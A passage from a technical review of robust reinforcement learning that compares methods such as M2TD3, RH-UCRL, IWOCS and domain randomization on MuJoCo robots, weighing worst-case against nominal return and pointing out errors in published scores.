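where η is the step size and ε sets the amount of noise. The adversary takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction. After one or more such steps, each player moves part of the way towards a running average of the parameters it has visited.

The noise is enough to escape the trap in the example. From the point where the gradient players stopped, two steps with η = 0.1 and ε = 1 lower θω from 0.5 to about 0.486 on average, which is towards the solution. Kamalaruban and colleagues expect the noise to make their method slightly worse on problems without such traps.

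MixedNE-LD still outputs a single policy, not a distribution over policies. In the main experiments, the noise also falls to less than 1% of its initial level after 100,000 updates. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore present the method as a more stable way to train, not as a better definition of robustness.

Kamalaruban and colleagues used the NR-MDP blend with an adversary's share (δ) of 0.1 and ran DDPG on eight tasks: Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher, Humanoid and InvertedPendulum. Each method had five seeds and 500,000 time steps per task. They trained every agent with the default mass and friction, then varied both in testing, with no adversary present. MixedNE-LD outperformed Tessler and colleagues' gradient method and a variant that looks one step ahead before each update. It also did well on InvertedPendulum, which Kamalaruban and colleagues describe as a failure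 case for the earlier work. The comparison isn't exact, because the failure that Tessler and colleagues discuss was in PR-MDP, not NR-MDP. MixedNE-LD also had more settings to tune on each task, because its search covered four levels of update noise as well as the six levels of action noise that every method tried.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained ordinary DDPG without an adversary, adding Langevin noise to its updates and maximizing the standard return. Their results were more surprising here. They report that this simpler method matched or beat gradient methods trained on the robust objective, and that removing the adversary did not hurt MixedNE-LD's performance. If so, much of the tolerance to altered mass and friction came from the noisy updates. We can't attribute a gain to the adversary alone when an experiment also changes the optimizer.

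Kamalaruban and colleagues also ran TD3 with adversary shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no adversary. They draw conclusions about the optimizer from these runs, not about how raising the share affects nominal return. With MixedNE-LD, robust TD3 outperformed SAC on every task except Walker, which shows that the method can compete with a stronger baseline than DDPG. But they warn that an overly conservative policy may perform worse, and they advise tuning δ carefully.

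In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) later compared Langevin noise, one of several remedies for unstable adversarial training, with QARL, in which the adversary starts by acting at random and gradually becomes more purposeful. They report that QARL had better overall performance and robustness than RARL and recent alternatives on several MuJoCo tasks. Early training in QARL is close to ordinary training with random disturbances, so the policy can learn the task before it has to withstand a capable opponent.

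### Optimism for the agent, pessimism about the adversary

The methods so far learn directly from rewards. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) introduces RH-UCRL (robust hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), which first learns a model that predicts the robot's next state, then trains the policy inside it. The model is an ensemble of neural networks. Their predictions differ where data are scarce, which gives an estimate of how far the model could be wrong.

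If μ is the predicted next state and Σ the estimated variance, the method allows any dynamics of the form

$$f(s, a, \bar a) = \mu(s, a, \bar a) + \beta\,\eta(s, a, \bar a)\,\Sigma^{1/2}(s, a, \bar a), \qquad \eta \in [-1, 1]$$

The constant β sets the width of the range, and η selects a point within it. Choosing η to maximize return gives an optimistic estimate *J*<sup>opt</sup>, while choosing it to minimize return gives a pessimistic estimate *J*<sup>pess</sup>. In each episode, RH-UCRL chooses

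$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_t^{\text{opt}}(\pi, \bar\pi), \qquad \bar\pi_t \in \arg\min_{\bar\pi} J_t^{\text{pess}}(\pi_t, \bar\pi)$$

Suppose the model predicts that a step will carry the robot forward 1.0 metre, with a range of 0.2 either way. RH-UCRL chooses the policy as though the step could reach 1.2 metres, and the adversary as though it could hold the robot to 0.8. It then runs both on the real system to collect data where the policy might do well and where the adversary might do harm. As the data accumulate, the range narrows and the optimistic and pessimistic estimates converge. Finally, RH-UCRL outputs the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of return.

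Curi and colleagues prove that the robust performance of RH-UCRL's policies approaches the best possible under certain conditions on the model. However, their bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it is of little practical use for episodes of 1,000 steps. The experiments matter more here because RH-UCRL has a natural standard counterpart, H-UCRL, which removes the adversary but keeps the learned model and the optimism. Comparing these two methods isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing RH-UCRL with DDPG.

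Curi and colleagues altered actions using the NR-MDP blend with α = 0.3, three times the share that Tessler and colleagues chose. If the policy commands 1 and the adversary −1, the motor receives 0.4. Curi and colleagues trained each method for 200 episodes on HalfCheetah, Hopper, InvertedPendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker, with five runs per task. To find the worst-case return, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for another 200 episodes. The result is the lowest return that one learning algorithm found, so a better adversary might find a lower one.

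Curi and colleagues report that H-UCRL had good average return but "an extreme drop in worst-case performance". RH-UCRL's average return was comparable to or better than that of the other methods, and it mostly had the best worst-case return. The average presumably covers episodes without the newly trained adversary, which would make it close to nominal return, since the action test has no grid of physical parameters to average over. They conclude that their robust policies often had better "non-robust performance" than policies from non-robust algorithms, and credit better exploration.

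Results were similar when the adversary instead applied separate forces to the body, as in RARL. In most tasks, RH-UCRL matched or beat H-UCRL on both average and worst-case return, and it was the only method to find a robust policy for InvertedPendulum. Exploring with both players was important in this setting, and robustness suffered when Curi and colleagues removed the pessimism or all exploration. These simplified versions did better when the adversary altered the agent's actions, perhaps because the two players then share the same action space and their combined actions already explore enough.

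In a separate test, where a pendulum starts hanging down and the policy must swing it upright, AR-DDPG didn't learn the swing in 200 episodes. H-UCRL and RH-UCRL did, and RH-UCRL's advantage over H-UCRL grew with the strength of the disturbance. AR-DDPG failed because it explored too little, so the result doesn't show how much return a trained action-robust policy gives up.

### From altered actions to altered physics

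Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that an action adversary can prepare a policy for different physics only if altered actions can simulate the change. Blending the adversary's actions with the agent's doesn't reproduce RARL's forces, which can act on parts of the body that no motor drives directly.

InvertedPendulum illustrates this limit. If the hinge has no friction, a heavier pole tips at the same rate for a given motion of the cart and only changes how strongly it pulls on the cart, which an extra force on the cart can reproduce. A longer pole tips more slowly, and no force on the cart can imitate this without also changing the cart's motion. Even a change that a force can reproduce may be larger than the policy trained for, because at α = 0.1 the blend can shift a command by at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

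Within these limits, some protection carried over to changes in mass and friction. Tessler and colleagues trained their policies with altered actions at the default mass, yet the policies beat DDPG on robots with other masses in most tasks. MixedNE-LD's policies performed better than those of the competing action-robust methods under changes in both mass and friction. Neither comparison shows how action-robust training compares with training directly on varied masses. Langevin noise also succeeded without an adversary, so it is unclear how much of the protection, if any, came from altered actions.

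Curi and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer. They trained RH-UCRL again for their altered-mass experiments, with an adversary that chose the mass, between 0.001 and 2 times the default on every robot except Swimmer. Its return stayed nearly constant across test masses except on Walker, while H-UCRL, trained only at the default mass, lost return as the mass changed, most clearly on HalfCheetah. RH-UCRL's robustness came from training on altered masses, and even this training can cover too narrow a range. On InvertedPendulum, an adversary without pessimistic exploration quickly settled on a very light pole and never tried another, so the policy trained against it performed poorly at other masses.

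## What does training for the worst physical parameters cost?

The effect on nominal return varies widely between robots. M2TD3, the worst-case version of TD3, very probably achieved a higher return than standard training on the nominal Ant, but probably a much lower one on the nominal HalfCheetah. These estimates are indirect because, in their main results, Tanabe and colleagues report M2TD3's worst-case and average returns over ranges of masses and frictions, but not its return at the default values. They measured its undisturbed return only in a separate experiment on disturbance forces, where it was within 10% of standard training's return on every task.

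### How M2TD3 works

In addition to the state and the action, M2TD3's critic takes the physical parameters ω as an input, so that one network can predict how the current policy would do with a light torso and with a heavy one. After a transition from state *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, training moves the critic's prediction towards

$$Q(s, a, \omega) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega)$$

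The same ω appears on both sides because M2TD3 assumes the physics stay fixed for the whole episode. The policy π doesn't receive ω, so a single policy has to control robots with different physics.

The critic is a differentiable function of ω, so M2TD3 can calculate which small change to the parameters would lower the predicted return most. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each episode, draw physical parameters from a sampler. Run the policy with exploration noise and store every transition together with its ω.
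2. At every time step, update the critic on a batch of 100 stored transitions.
3. At every second step, use the critic to compare five candidates for the worst parameters and select the one with the lowest predicted return.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the return at that candidate and, at the same time, adjust the candidate to lower it. Leave the other four candidates where they are.
5. Redraw any candidate that has become redundant, then update the sampler.

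Step 4 uses simultaneous gradient steps to avoid the divergence that alternating best replies can cause.

M2TD3 uses five candidates for the worst parameters because the worst can jump from one part of the range to another. In a HalfCheetah scenario with friction between 0.1 and 4.0, the worst friction level kept switching between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. A single candidate near 0.1 could stay there while the policy became good on slippery floors and remained bad on sticky ones. M2TD3 therefore redraws a candidate at random if it comes within 0.1 of another, or if it has been the worst of the five in no more than about 5% of recent updates.

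Tanabe and colleagues tested these choices on InvertedPendulum with a varying pole mass. The worst-case return was 822 with five candidates, 577 with one and 907 with ten. It fell to 541 without the rule that replaces rarely selected candidates. Removing the distance rule did not lower it.

The sampler in step 1 draws parameters uniformly for the first 100,000 steps. It then draws them from around the five candidates, favoring those that are most often the worst. The spread around each candidate shrinks from half the width of the range to a twentieth of it by the middle of training. In the second half of training, M2TD3 therefore trains on parameters close to the default mainly when a candidate is near it, while domain randomization still samples the whole range uniformly.

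SoftM2TD3, a milder variant of M2TD3, updates its policy using all five candidates, weighted by how often each has been the worst, instead of only the current worst one. The weights start equal, so early training resembles domain randomization over five settings. Compared with M2TD3, SoftM2TD3 raised average return by 2–12% in the Ant and HalfCheetah scenarios with the full parameter ranges, but lowered it in the corresponding Hopper and Walker2d scenarios.

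### Worst-case return against average return

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 scenarios from six robots, each with one to three varying parameters. They trained ten policies per method and scenario, for 2, 4 or 5 million steps depending on the number of parameters. They tested each policy on every combination of ten equally spaced values per parameter, or 10, 100 or 1,000 settings, and ran 30 episodes at each setting.

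The table compares M2TD3 with domain randomization, which also used TD3, and with standard TD3 trained only at the default values. Each cell gives the worst-case return followed by the average return.

| Scenario (varying parameters) | Standard TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 (torso mass) | 2,220 / 2,760 | 3,510 / 5,250 | 3,840 / 4,510 |
| Ant 2 (torso and one leg mass) | 1,590 / 2,280 | 1,640 / 6,320 | 4,130 / 5,440 |
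| HalfCheetah 1 (friction) | −340 / 2,790 | 3,190 / 5,930 | 3,140 / 3,890 |
| Hopper 1 (friction) | 400 / 2,390 | 528 / 2,570 | 621 / 2,680 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 (torso mass) | 85,000 / 103,000 | 96,800 / 112,000 | 93,300 / 108,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 (pole mass) | 24 / 734 | 318 / 932 | 822 / 966 |
| Walker2d 1 (friction) | 680 / 3,120 | 2,190 / 3,590 | 2,830 / 3,700 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 (friction up to 3.0) | 30 / 3,730 | 6,760 / 8,110 | 5,270 / 6,000 |
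| Small Hopper 1 (friction up to 2.0) | 2,840 / 2,970 | 3,420 / 3,440 | 2,880 / 2,960 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 scenarios, and domain randomization had the higher average return in 13. This is roughly what one would expect from their objectives. In Ant 2, M2TD3's average return was 14% lower than domain randomization's, but its worst-case return was two and a half times as high. Someone who needs to avoid failure at every mass might well accept the lower average.

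On HalfCheetah 1, the two methods were level in worst-case return, but M2TD3's average return was 34% lower. On Walker2d 1 and InvertedPendulum 1, M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return without losing any average return.

M2TD3 compared even worse with domain randomization in the two scenarios with smaller uncertainty sets, where domain randomization won on both measures. In principle, a method that maximizes the minimum return should have the higher minimum, however narrow the parameter range. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that M2TD3 may have converged to suboptimal policies, because worst-case optimization tends to be less stable than optimizing an average. When return varies little across the range, raising the average is likely to raise the minimum too, so the easier optimization problem can give the better result. If they are right, part of M2TD3's shortfall on HalfCheetah comes from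 a training failure that a better algorithm might avoid.

M2TD3 had a higher average return than standard TD3 in 16 of the 19 scenarios. This is weak evidence about nominal return, because the grids consist mostly of non-nominal settings.

### Why M3DDPG and RARL did worse

M3DDPG is a 2019 method for training several interacting agents. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it to physical parameters by treating the choice of ω as a second agent. Its critic also takes ω as an input, but the training target is different:

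$$Q(s, a, \omega) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{\omega'} Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega')$$

The minimum over ω′ in M3DDPG's critic lets the parameters change to their worst values at the next step. For example, the critic allows for a torso that becomes heavy whenever the robot has to lift it and light whenever its weight would help, whereas M2TD3's critic evaluates a torso that is always heavy or always light.

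M3DDPG is built on DDPG, so the fair comparison is with M2-DDPG, the DDPG version of M2TD3. M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case return in 17 of the 19 scenarios, often by a wide margin. On HalfCheetah 1, it scored 2,240 in the worst case and 3,500 on average, while M3DDPG scored −130 and 1,010. M3DDPG is more cautious because it guards against parameter changes within an episode, but the tests kept the parameters fixed throughout each episode.

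The choice of base algorithm mattered about as much. On Ant 1, M2-DDPG's worst-case return was 1,280 and M2TD3's was 3,840. A reader comparing a robust method built on DDPG with a standard one built on TD3 could easily attribute this gap to robust training.

RARL did much worse. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it so that its adversary picks physical parameters, and ran it with DDPG and TRPO. With DDPG, its average return was negative in every Ant and HalfCheetah scenario that used the full parameter ranges. On Walker2d 1, the DDPG version averaged 150 and the TRPO version 379, while standard TD3 averaged 3,120 without robust training. These RARL policies never learned to walk properly, so the gap doesn't measure how much return a working policy loses through robust training.

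### What M2TD3 earns on the nominal task

When the uncertainty set contains the default parameter values, M2TD3's nominal return is at least as high as its worst-case return. The nominal return lost by training with M2TD3 instead of standard TD3 is therefore at most TD3's nominal return minus M2TD3's worst-case return. Tanabe and colleagues report TD3's nominal return for several robots.

Standard TD3 had a return of 3,020 on the nominal Ant. M2TD3's worst return across the ten torso masses in Ant 1, a range that includes the nominal mass, was 3,840. If its return at the nominal mass was at least that high, it beat standard TD3 by at least 27%. The table applies the same reasoning to other scenarios. A negative upper limit on the loss in nominal return means that the robust policy must have had a higher nominal return than the standard one.

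| Scenario | Standard TD3's nominal return | Highest possible nominal cost of domain randomization | Highest possible nominal cost of M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,020 | −16% | −27% |
| Ant 2 | 3,020 | +46% | −37% |
| Small Hopper 1 | 3,010 | −14% | +4% |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 108,000 | +10% | +14% |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 1,000 | +68% | +18% |

The limits depend on the grid, so they could be wrong if return dips between two test settings. This is unlikely for Ant 1. The nominal torso mass of 0.33 is between the grid points at 0.10 and 0.42, and M2TD3's return would have to drop by more than 800 and recover between those points. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the difference between 3,840 and 3,020, which is more than four times its standard error. The evidence for domain randomization on Small Hopper 1 is weaker, because the difference there is just under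 two standard errors.

The gain on Ant is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Domain randomization used the same TD3 algorithm and averaged 5,250 across the masses of Ant 1, so 3,020 is unlikely to be the best return a policy can get on the nominal robot. The policies for Ant 2 also trained for 4 million steps, twice as long as those for Ant 1, which may explain part of the larger gain there.

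The loss can be small even when its upper limit is large. Domain randomization's limit of 68% on InvertedPendulum 1 comes from its poor performance with very light poles, and its average of 932 out of a possible 1,000 suggests that it balanced most other poles well. The worst-case returns on Hopper 1 are similarly uninformative. This way of calculating a limit doesn't work for Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, because their ranges exclude the nominal torso mass.

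M2TD3 is most likely to have lost nominal return on HalfCheetah. The friction levels that were at times the worst during training include 0.5, which is close to the default of 0.4. Tanabe and colleagues also note that M2TD3's return varies less across parameters than domain randomization's. M2TD3's nominal return on HalfCheetah 1 is therefore probably close to its average of 3,890.

Returns much higher than 3,890 are possible on the nominal HalfCheetah. Domain randomization earned 6,760 even at the worst grid setting of Small HalfCheetah 1, whose range includes the default friction. Standard TD3 earned 11,300 on the undisturbed HalfCheetah in the experiments with forces. A nominal return of 3,890 would be 42% below the first figure and 66% below the second. The true loss could differ quite a bit from either percentage, since 3,890 is a guess and the 11,300 comes from a different set of runs,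 but it would be surprising if there were no loss.

A large loss of nominal return seems unlikely on Walker2d. M2TD3 averaged 4,720 when friction and torso mass varied, and 4,270 when thigh mass varied as well. Standard TD3 had a return of 4,180 on the undisturbed Walker2d in the force experiments. Both M2TD3 averages exceed this, even though they cover mostly unfavorable physics.

### Undisturbed return after training with forces

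For the force experiments, Tanabe and colleagues used the tasks from the 2017 RARL experiments and replaced M2TD3's candidate parameters with an adversary network that applies forces to the robot. They trained five policies per method for 2 million steps. To estimate worst-case return, they trained three new adversaries against each finished policy and took the lowest return recorded at any checkpoint.

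The main experiments don't include this direct comparison. The table lists undisturbed return first and worst-case return second, and the loss in nominal return is calculated from the undisturbed figures.

| Task | Standard TD3 | M2TD3 | Nominal cost of M2TD3 | RARL on TD3 | Nominal cost of RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,300 / 10,200 | 11,500 / 10,700 | −2% | 10,400 / 10,000 | +8% |
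| Hopper | 3,480 / 500 | 3,250 / 2,640 | +7% | 2,420 / 820 | +30% |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 / 30 | 1,000 / 830 | 0% | 630 / 40 | +37% |
| Swimmer | 142 / 96 | 138 / 114 | +3% | 121 / 80 | +15% |
| Walker2d | 4,180 / 3,740 | 4,590 / 4,260 | −10% | 3,950 / 3,110 | +6% |

M2TD3's gains and losses in undisturbed return are all smaller than the variation between runs. On Walker2d, for example, the standard error is 1,050. The results can't rule out a loss of several percent, but they show a large gain in robustness on Hopper and InvertedPendulum with little or no loss of undisturbed return. InvertedPendulum is the clearest case, because both methods reach the maximum undisturbed return but only M2TD3 usually survives a trained adversary.

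RARL had lower undisturbed return than standard TD3 on all five tasks and lower worst-case return on three, so it did not reliably improve robustness. This fits the view that its losses come from unstable training.

When re-tested with TRPO, the base algorithm of the original RARL experiments, RARL scored only 290 on the undisturbed Hopper and 320 on Walker2d, while the best policies of Pinto and colleagues had scored 3,590 and 5,854. The earlier figures are the best of 50 runs and the new ones are means of five, but selection alone can hardly explain such a large gap. Tanabe and colleagues point out that TRPO often needs more interaction than algorithms that reuse old data, so 2 million steps may have been too few. The re-test suggests that the 2017 results are not easy to reproduce with limited training, but it doesn't refute them.

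M2TD3 reached 11,500 on the undisturbed HalfCheetah robot after training with forces, so the algorithm can learn a fast run. If its nominal return after training on varied friction really was close to the earlier estimate of 3,890, the cause must be the range of friction or M2TD3's difficulty in finding good policies for that range.

### Solving a series of ordinary problems

The unstable part of worst-case training is adjusting a policy and an adversary together. The 2024 method IWOCS (incremental worst-case search) from Zouitine and colleagues avoids this by training a separate ordinary policy for each difficult setting that it finds:

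1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the parameters at which the current policy earns least.
3. Hold the physics fixed at those parameters and train a new policy there with SAC.
4. Combine the stored policies. In each state, select the one with the lowest predicted return and carry out its action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search finds nothing worse or the training budget runs out.

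The justification is an identity that holds for rectangular uncertainty sets:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\omega} J(\pi, \omega) = \min_{\omega} \max_\pi J(\pi, \omega)$$

The right-hand side of the identity is a search for the setting where a policy trained specifically for that setting does worst, and each such policy can be found by solving an ordinary training problem. The identity isn't guaranteed to hold for the MuJoCo sets, which aren't rectangular, so it is only a guide here. Even with rectangular sets, IWOCS can stop at the wrong answer because it chooses the next setting heuristically.

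Zouitine and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid world in which an agent can take one of three corridors to its goal. Wind can push the agent back with probability α in the shortest corridor, α³ in the middle one and α⁶ in the longest. With no wind, the shortest corridor is best. At α = 0.5, the probabilities are 50%, 12.5% and about 1.6%, so a detour becomes attractive. An agent that always takes the detour uses extra steps when there is no wind. Unlike the losses from unstable training, this loss comes from robustness itself, and no better algorithm could remove it unless the agent could detect the wind.

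The lowest prediction in step 4 can be badly wrong if the network's policy never visited the current state. IWOCS therefore trains a model of the physics alongside each specialist. A specialist is eligible only if its model accurately predicted the robot's latest movement. If none qualifies, IWOCS uses the default policy.

This check also helps IWOCS identify the robot it is controlling. A specialist for a very heavy torso will tend to be ineligible when the torso is light, because its model predicts the wrong movements. On the nominal task, IWOCS probably uses the default policy much of the time, since the specialists trained on extreme physics. Its nominal return should then be close to that of domain randomization.

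Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with the published results for M2TD3 in 11 scenarios with two or three varying parameters. They rescaled returns so that standard TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 where it beats standard TD3. In the worst case, IWOCS averaged 1.88 and domain randomization averaged 0.70. A variant, IWOCS\*, which searches a plain grid in step 2, averaged 2.04. IWOCS was weak on Ant, possibly because a robot with almost no mass or friction moves too chaotically to provide useful training data.

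The worst-case scores appear to contain scaling errors. In five of the 11 scenarios, they match the published returns only if standard TD3's return is wrong by a factor of ten. On HumanoidStandup 2, for example, M2TD3's worst-case return was 65,000, below standard TD3's 73,000, yet its rescaled score indicates a large improvement. Correcting the errors would change individual scores considerably, but IWOCS would still lead overall because of its very high returns on Hopper.

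Reversing the rescaling recovers the returns for scenarios without such errors. On HalfCheetah 2, which varies friction and torso mass, IWOCS\* earned about 3,020 in the worst case and 6,280 on average. M2TD3 earned 2,610 and 4,350, and domain randomization 2,120 and 5,790. IWOCS\* did better than the other two on both measures, so M2TD3's worst-case return there did not require such a low average. On InvertedPendulum 2, IWOCS earned about 1,000, the maximum, even in the worst case. The range contains the nominal masses, so IWOCS must lose almost no nominal return there.

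IWOCS had a higher average return than domain randomization in nine of the 11 scenarios, although domain randomization maximizes the average directly. Zouitine and colleagues credit the fallback policy and the use of several specialists, which may avoid the compromises a single policy has to make. IWOCS also had the advantage of using SAC while its rivals used TD3, and its search for bad parameters appears not to count toward the training budget of 4 or 5 million steps. With the published settings, one search can run 6,000 episodes, or up to 6 million steps.

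### Limiting how fast the parameters change

A second 2024 proposal, the time-constrained robust MDP, keeps the adversary but slows it down. At each step, the adversary may move the parameters by at most a distance *L*:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + b_t, \qquad \lVert b_t \rVert \le L$$

Zouitine and colleagues trained with *L* = 0.001 on parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. At that speed, a parameter needs 1,000 steps, usually a whole episode, to cross its range. The adversary's best move now depends on the current parameters, so a policy that can't observe them lacks information it may need. Zouitine and colleagues therefore tested three versions. The oracle version gives the policy the true parameters, the stacked version gives it the previous state and action as clues, and the plain one gives it only the current state.

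They applied the constraint (TC) to both M2TD3 and RARL on five robots with three varying parameters each, and trained every method for 5 million steps. The table gives scores averaged over the robots, scaled so that standard TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The slow-adversary column uses the adversary described earlier, and the other two columns use fixed parameters from the grid.

| Method | Return against slow adversary | Worst-case return on grid | Average return on grid |
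|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TC-M2TD3, plain | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| TC-M2TD3, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| TC-M2TD3, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TC-RARL, plain | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The plain version of TC-M2TD3 seems to gain almost three times as much average return over standard training as M2TD3 does, with no loss in the worst case. These figures are means across robots, and the results for individual robots differ widely. On HalfCheetah, TC-M2TD3 scored 1.49 in the worst case and 3.71 on average, and it also beat M2TD3 on both measures on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, its average score rose to 1.60 but its worst-case score fell to −0.06, so it was no more robust than standard TD3 at the worst masses. The HumanoidStandup results vary too much between runs to support a conclusion.

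Zouitine and colleagues attribute the improvement to less conservative training, since they describe existing robust algorithms as letting the parameters change arbitrarily at every step. That description fits M3DDPG well, but the original M2TD3 holds the parameters fixed for each episode and uses the same ω on both sides of its critic's target. TC-M2TD3 also replaces the five candidates and the rules for redrawing them with an adversary network. The gain over M2TD3 therefore can't come simply from forbidding sudden changes in the physical parameters.

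A slow adversary may instead make training more like domain randomization. If an episode starts from random parameters and the adversary can barely move them, the policy trains over most of the uncertainty set rather than only in its worst corners. TC-RARL's results support this, with average-return scores close to those of domain randomization on Ant (1.67 and 1.65), HalfCheetah (2.27 and 2.31) and Hopper (1.79 and 2.08).

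TC-M2TD3 did much better on average than domain randomization on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so its resemblance to domain randomization can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause of the difference is the critic, which receives the physical parameters in TC-M2TD3 but not in domain randomization. A critic that receives the robot's mass, for example, can give the policy more accurate feedback, even if the policy never receives it.

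Giving M2TD3's policy the parameters without slowing the adversary raised its average score only from 1.00 to 1.40, less than half of what the plain version of TC-M2TD3 achieved without them. In principle, an oracle policy could lose no nominal performance, because it could behave exactly like a standard policy whenever it observes the default values. M2TD3's policy may have had too little practice outside the worst settings to learn how to use the parameters.

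## What do the standardized robust benchmarks show?

Robust methods differ widely in how well they cope with changed physics on the standardized benchmarks, but these benchmarks include few measurements of nominal return. On the RRLS test robots, domain randomization had the highest average return and M2TD3 usually had the highest worst-case return, but nominal returns are missing for every method. An older comparison on a simple balancing task did measure performance without disturbances. Domain randomization made a policy far more robust with little or no loss of undisturbed performance, while RARL performed worse than standard training without disturbances.

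### How RRLS compares methods

Zouitine and colleagues designed RRLS so that different research groups can test their policies on the same robots. The uncertainty sets for its six tasks follow the M2TD3 experiments for physical parameters and the RARL experiments for disturbing forces. A function in the code returns the same grid of test robots to every user.

Their own comparison covers the five tasks other than InvertedPendulum, varies three parameters in each, and leaves out the disturbing forces. They trained ten policies per method and task for 5 million steps, and built every method on TD3 with networks of the same size. They compared standard TD3 with domain randomization, M2TD3, NR-MDP and a version of RARL whose adversary changes the physical parameters. NR-MDP is the only one of the four robust methods that never trains on robots with a different mass or friction, but almost all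 the robots in the test grid differ in this way.

Zouitine and colleagues convert each return *v* into a score, on the same scale as in their time-constrained experiments:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert}$$

Standard TD3 scores 0 by construction, and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task because it beat TD3 on all of them. A score of 0.5 means half of M2TD3's improvement over TD3, and a negative score means a lower return than TD3. The table gives the worst-case score followed by the average score.

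| Task | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 / 1.65 | 1 / 1 | 0.44 / 0.69 | −0.25 / 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 / 2.31 | 1 / 1 | 0.13 / −1.30 | −0.10 / −0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.86 / 2.08 | 1 / 1 | 0.50 / −0.99 | −0.31 / −0.85 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 / 1.15 | 1 / 1 | 0.44 / 0.47 | −2.22 / −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 0.57 / 1.22 | 1 / 1 | 0.12 / −0.35 | −0.04 / −1.08 |
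| Mean | 0.52 / 1.68 | 1 / 1 | 0.33 / −0.30 | −0.58 / −0.58 |

The mean scores for domain randomization and RARL are identical to those in the time-constrained experiments. They evidently come from the same training runs, so the two papers are not independent evidence for these scores.

RARL had a better worst-case return than standard training on all five tasks, but a lower average return on three of them. Zouitine and colleagues cite this as an example of how robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use. They also misreport one comparison, writing that RARL had a better worst case than domain randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In their scores, RARL did worse on those three tasks and better on the other two, Ant and HumanoidStandup.

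### How much of the ranking is noise

Scores vary a lot between training runs. The mean worst-case score has a standard deviation of 1.16 for domain randomization, 1.01 for M2TD3, 0.73 for RARL and 0.45 for NR-MDP. Zouitine and colleagues warn that this variation often rules out statistical conclusions, especially on HumanoidStandup, where the standard deviation is 3.32 for M2TD3 and 4.1 for domain randomization.

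HumanoidStandup also distorts the means. M2TD3's worst-case return there was about 7,300 points above TD3's, but the standard error of that difference is about 9,300, so the gap could be chance. Every score on the task is a return divided by that gap. NR-MDP's score of −2.22 on this task accounts for most of its mean of −0.58. Its mean worst-case score over the other four tasks is about −0.18, only slightly worse than standard training.

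With ten runs per method, M2TD3's lead over domain randomization in worst-case return is clear only on Ant, where it is nearly ten times its standard error. The lead is just under two standard errors on Walker2d and well under one on Hopper and HumanoidStandup. Domain randomization's lead in average return is much clearer, at more than four standard errors on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

HalfCheetah is the one task where domain randomization also had the better worst-case score, though not by a significant margin. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot doesn't need a cautious policy because it stays well balanced even when its mass or friction changes. It still needs some training for these changes, since standard TD3's return dropped to −546 at the worst setting. But training for the average could be enough if good balance lets a policy do well at the hardest settings without giving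 up much speed at the others. Unstable worst-case optimization, which Tanabe and colleagues suspected in their own HalfCheetah results, would explain the scores equally well.

### From scores back to returns

Zouitine and colleagues also publish the returns behind the scores. These are the HalfCheetah returns, rounded to whole points:

| Method | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
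| Standard TD3 | −546 | 2,351 |
| Domain randomization | 2,211 | 6,170 |
| M2TD3 | 2,032 | 4,001 |
| RARL | −212 | 207 |
| NR-MDP | −819 | 1,389 |

For example, domain randomization's worst-case score of 1.07 is (2,211 + 546) / (2,032 + 546). M2TD3's average unnormalized return was 35% lower than domain randomization's on HalfCheetah, 29% lower on Hopper and 26% lower on Ant.

A policy that fails can also score 1. On Ant, a score of 1 corresponds to a worst-case return of 2,323, compared with −124 for standard TD3. On Hopper, it corresponds to 274, compared with 69 for TD3, on a task where a good policy earns more than 3,000. Every method in the comparison, including M2TD3, can barely control at least one of the test hoppers.

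None of the published figures is a nominal return. The closest data are learning curves, which show the return per episode during training. On Walker2d, M2TD3 learned more slowly than TD3 at first but had the highest return after 5 million steps. Zouitine and colleagues don't state which physics these episodes used. If they all used the nominal physics, M2TD3 beat standard training on the nominal task. If each method ran on its own training robots, M2TD3 had a higher return on deliberately difficult walkers than TD3 had on the nominal one, and it would probably do at least as well on an easier robot. In either case, robust training probably increased the nominal return on Walker2d, as it did in the M2TD3 experiments with disturbing forces.

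### The lowest-scoring method may be strong on the nominal task

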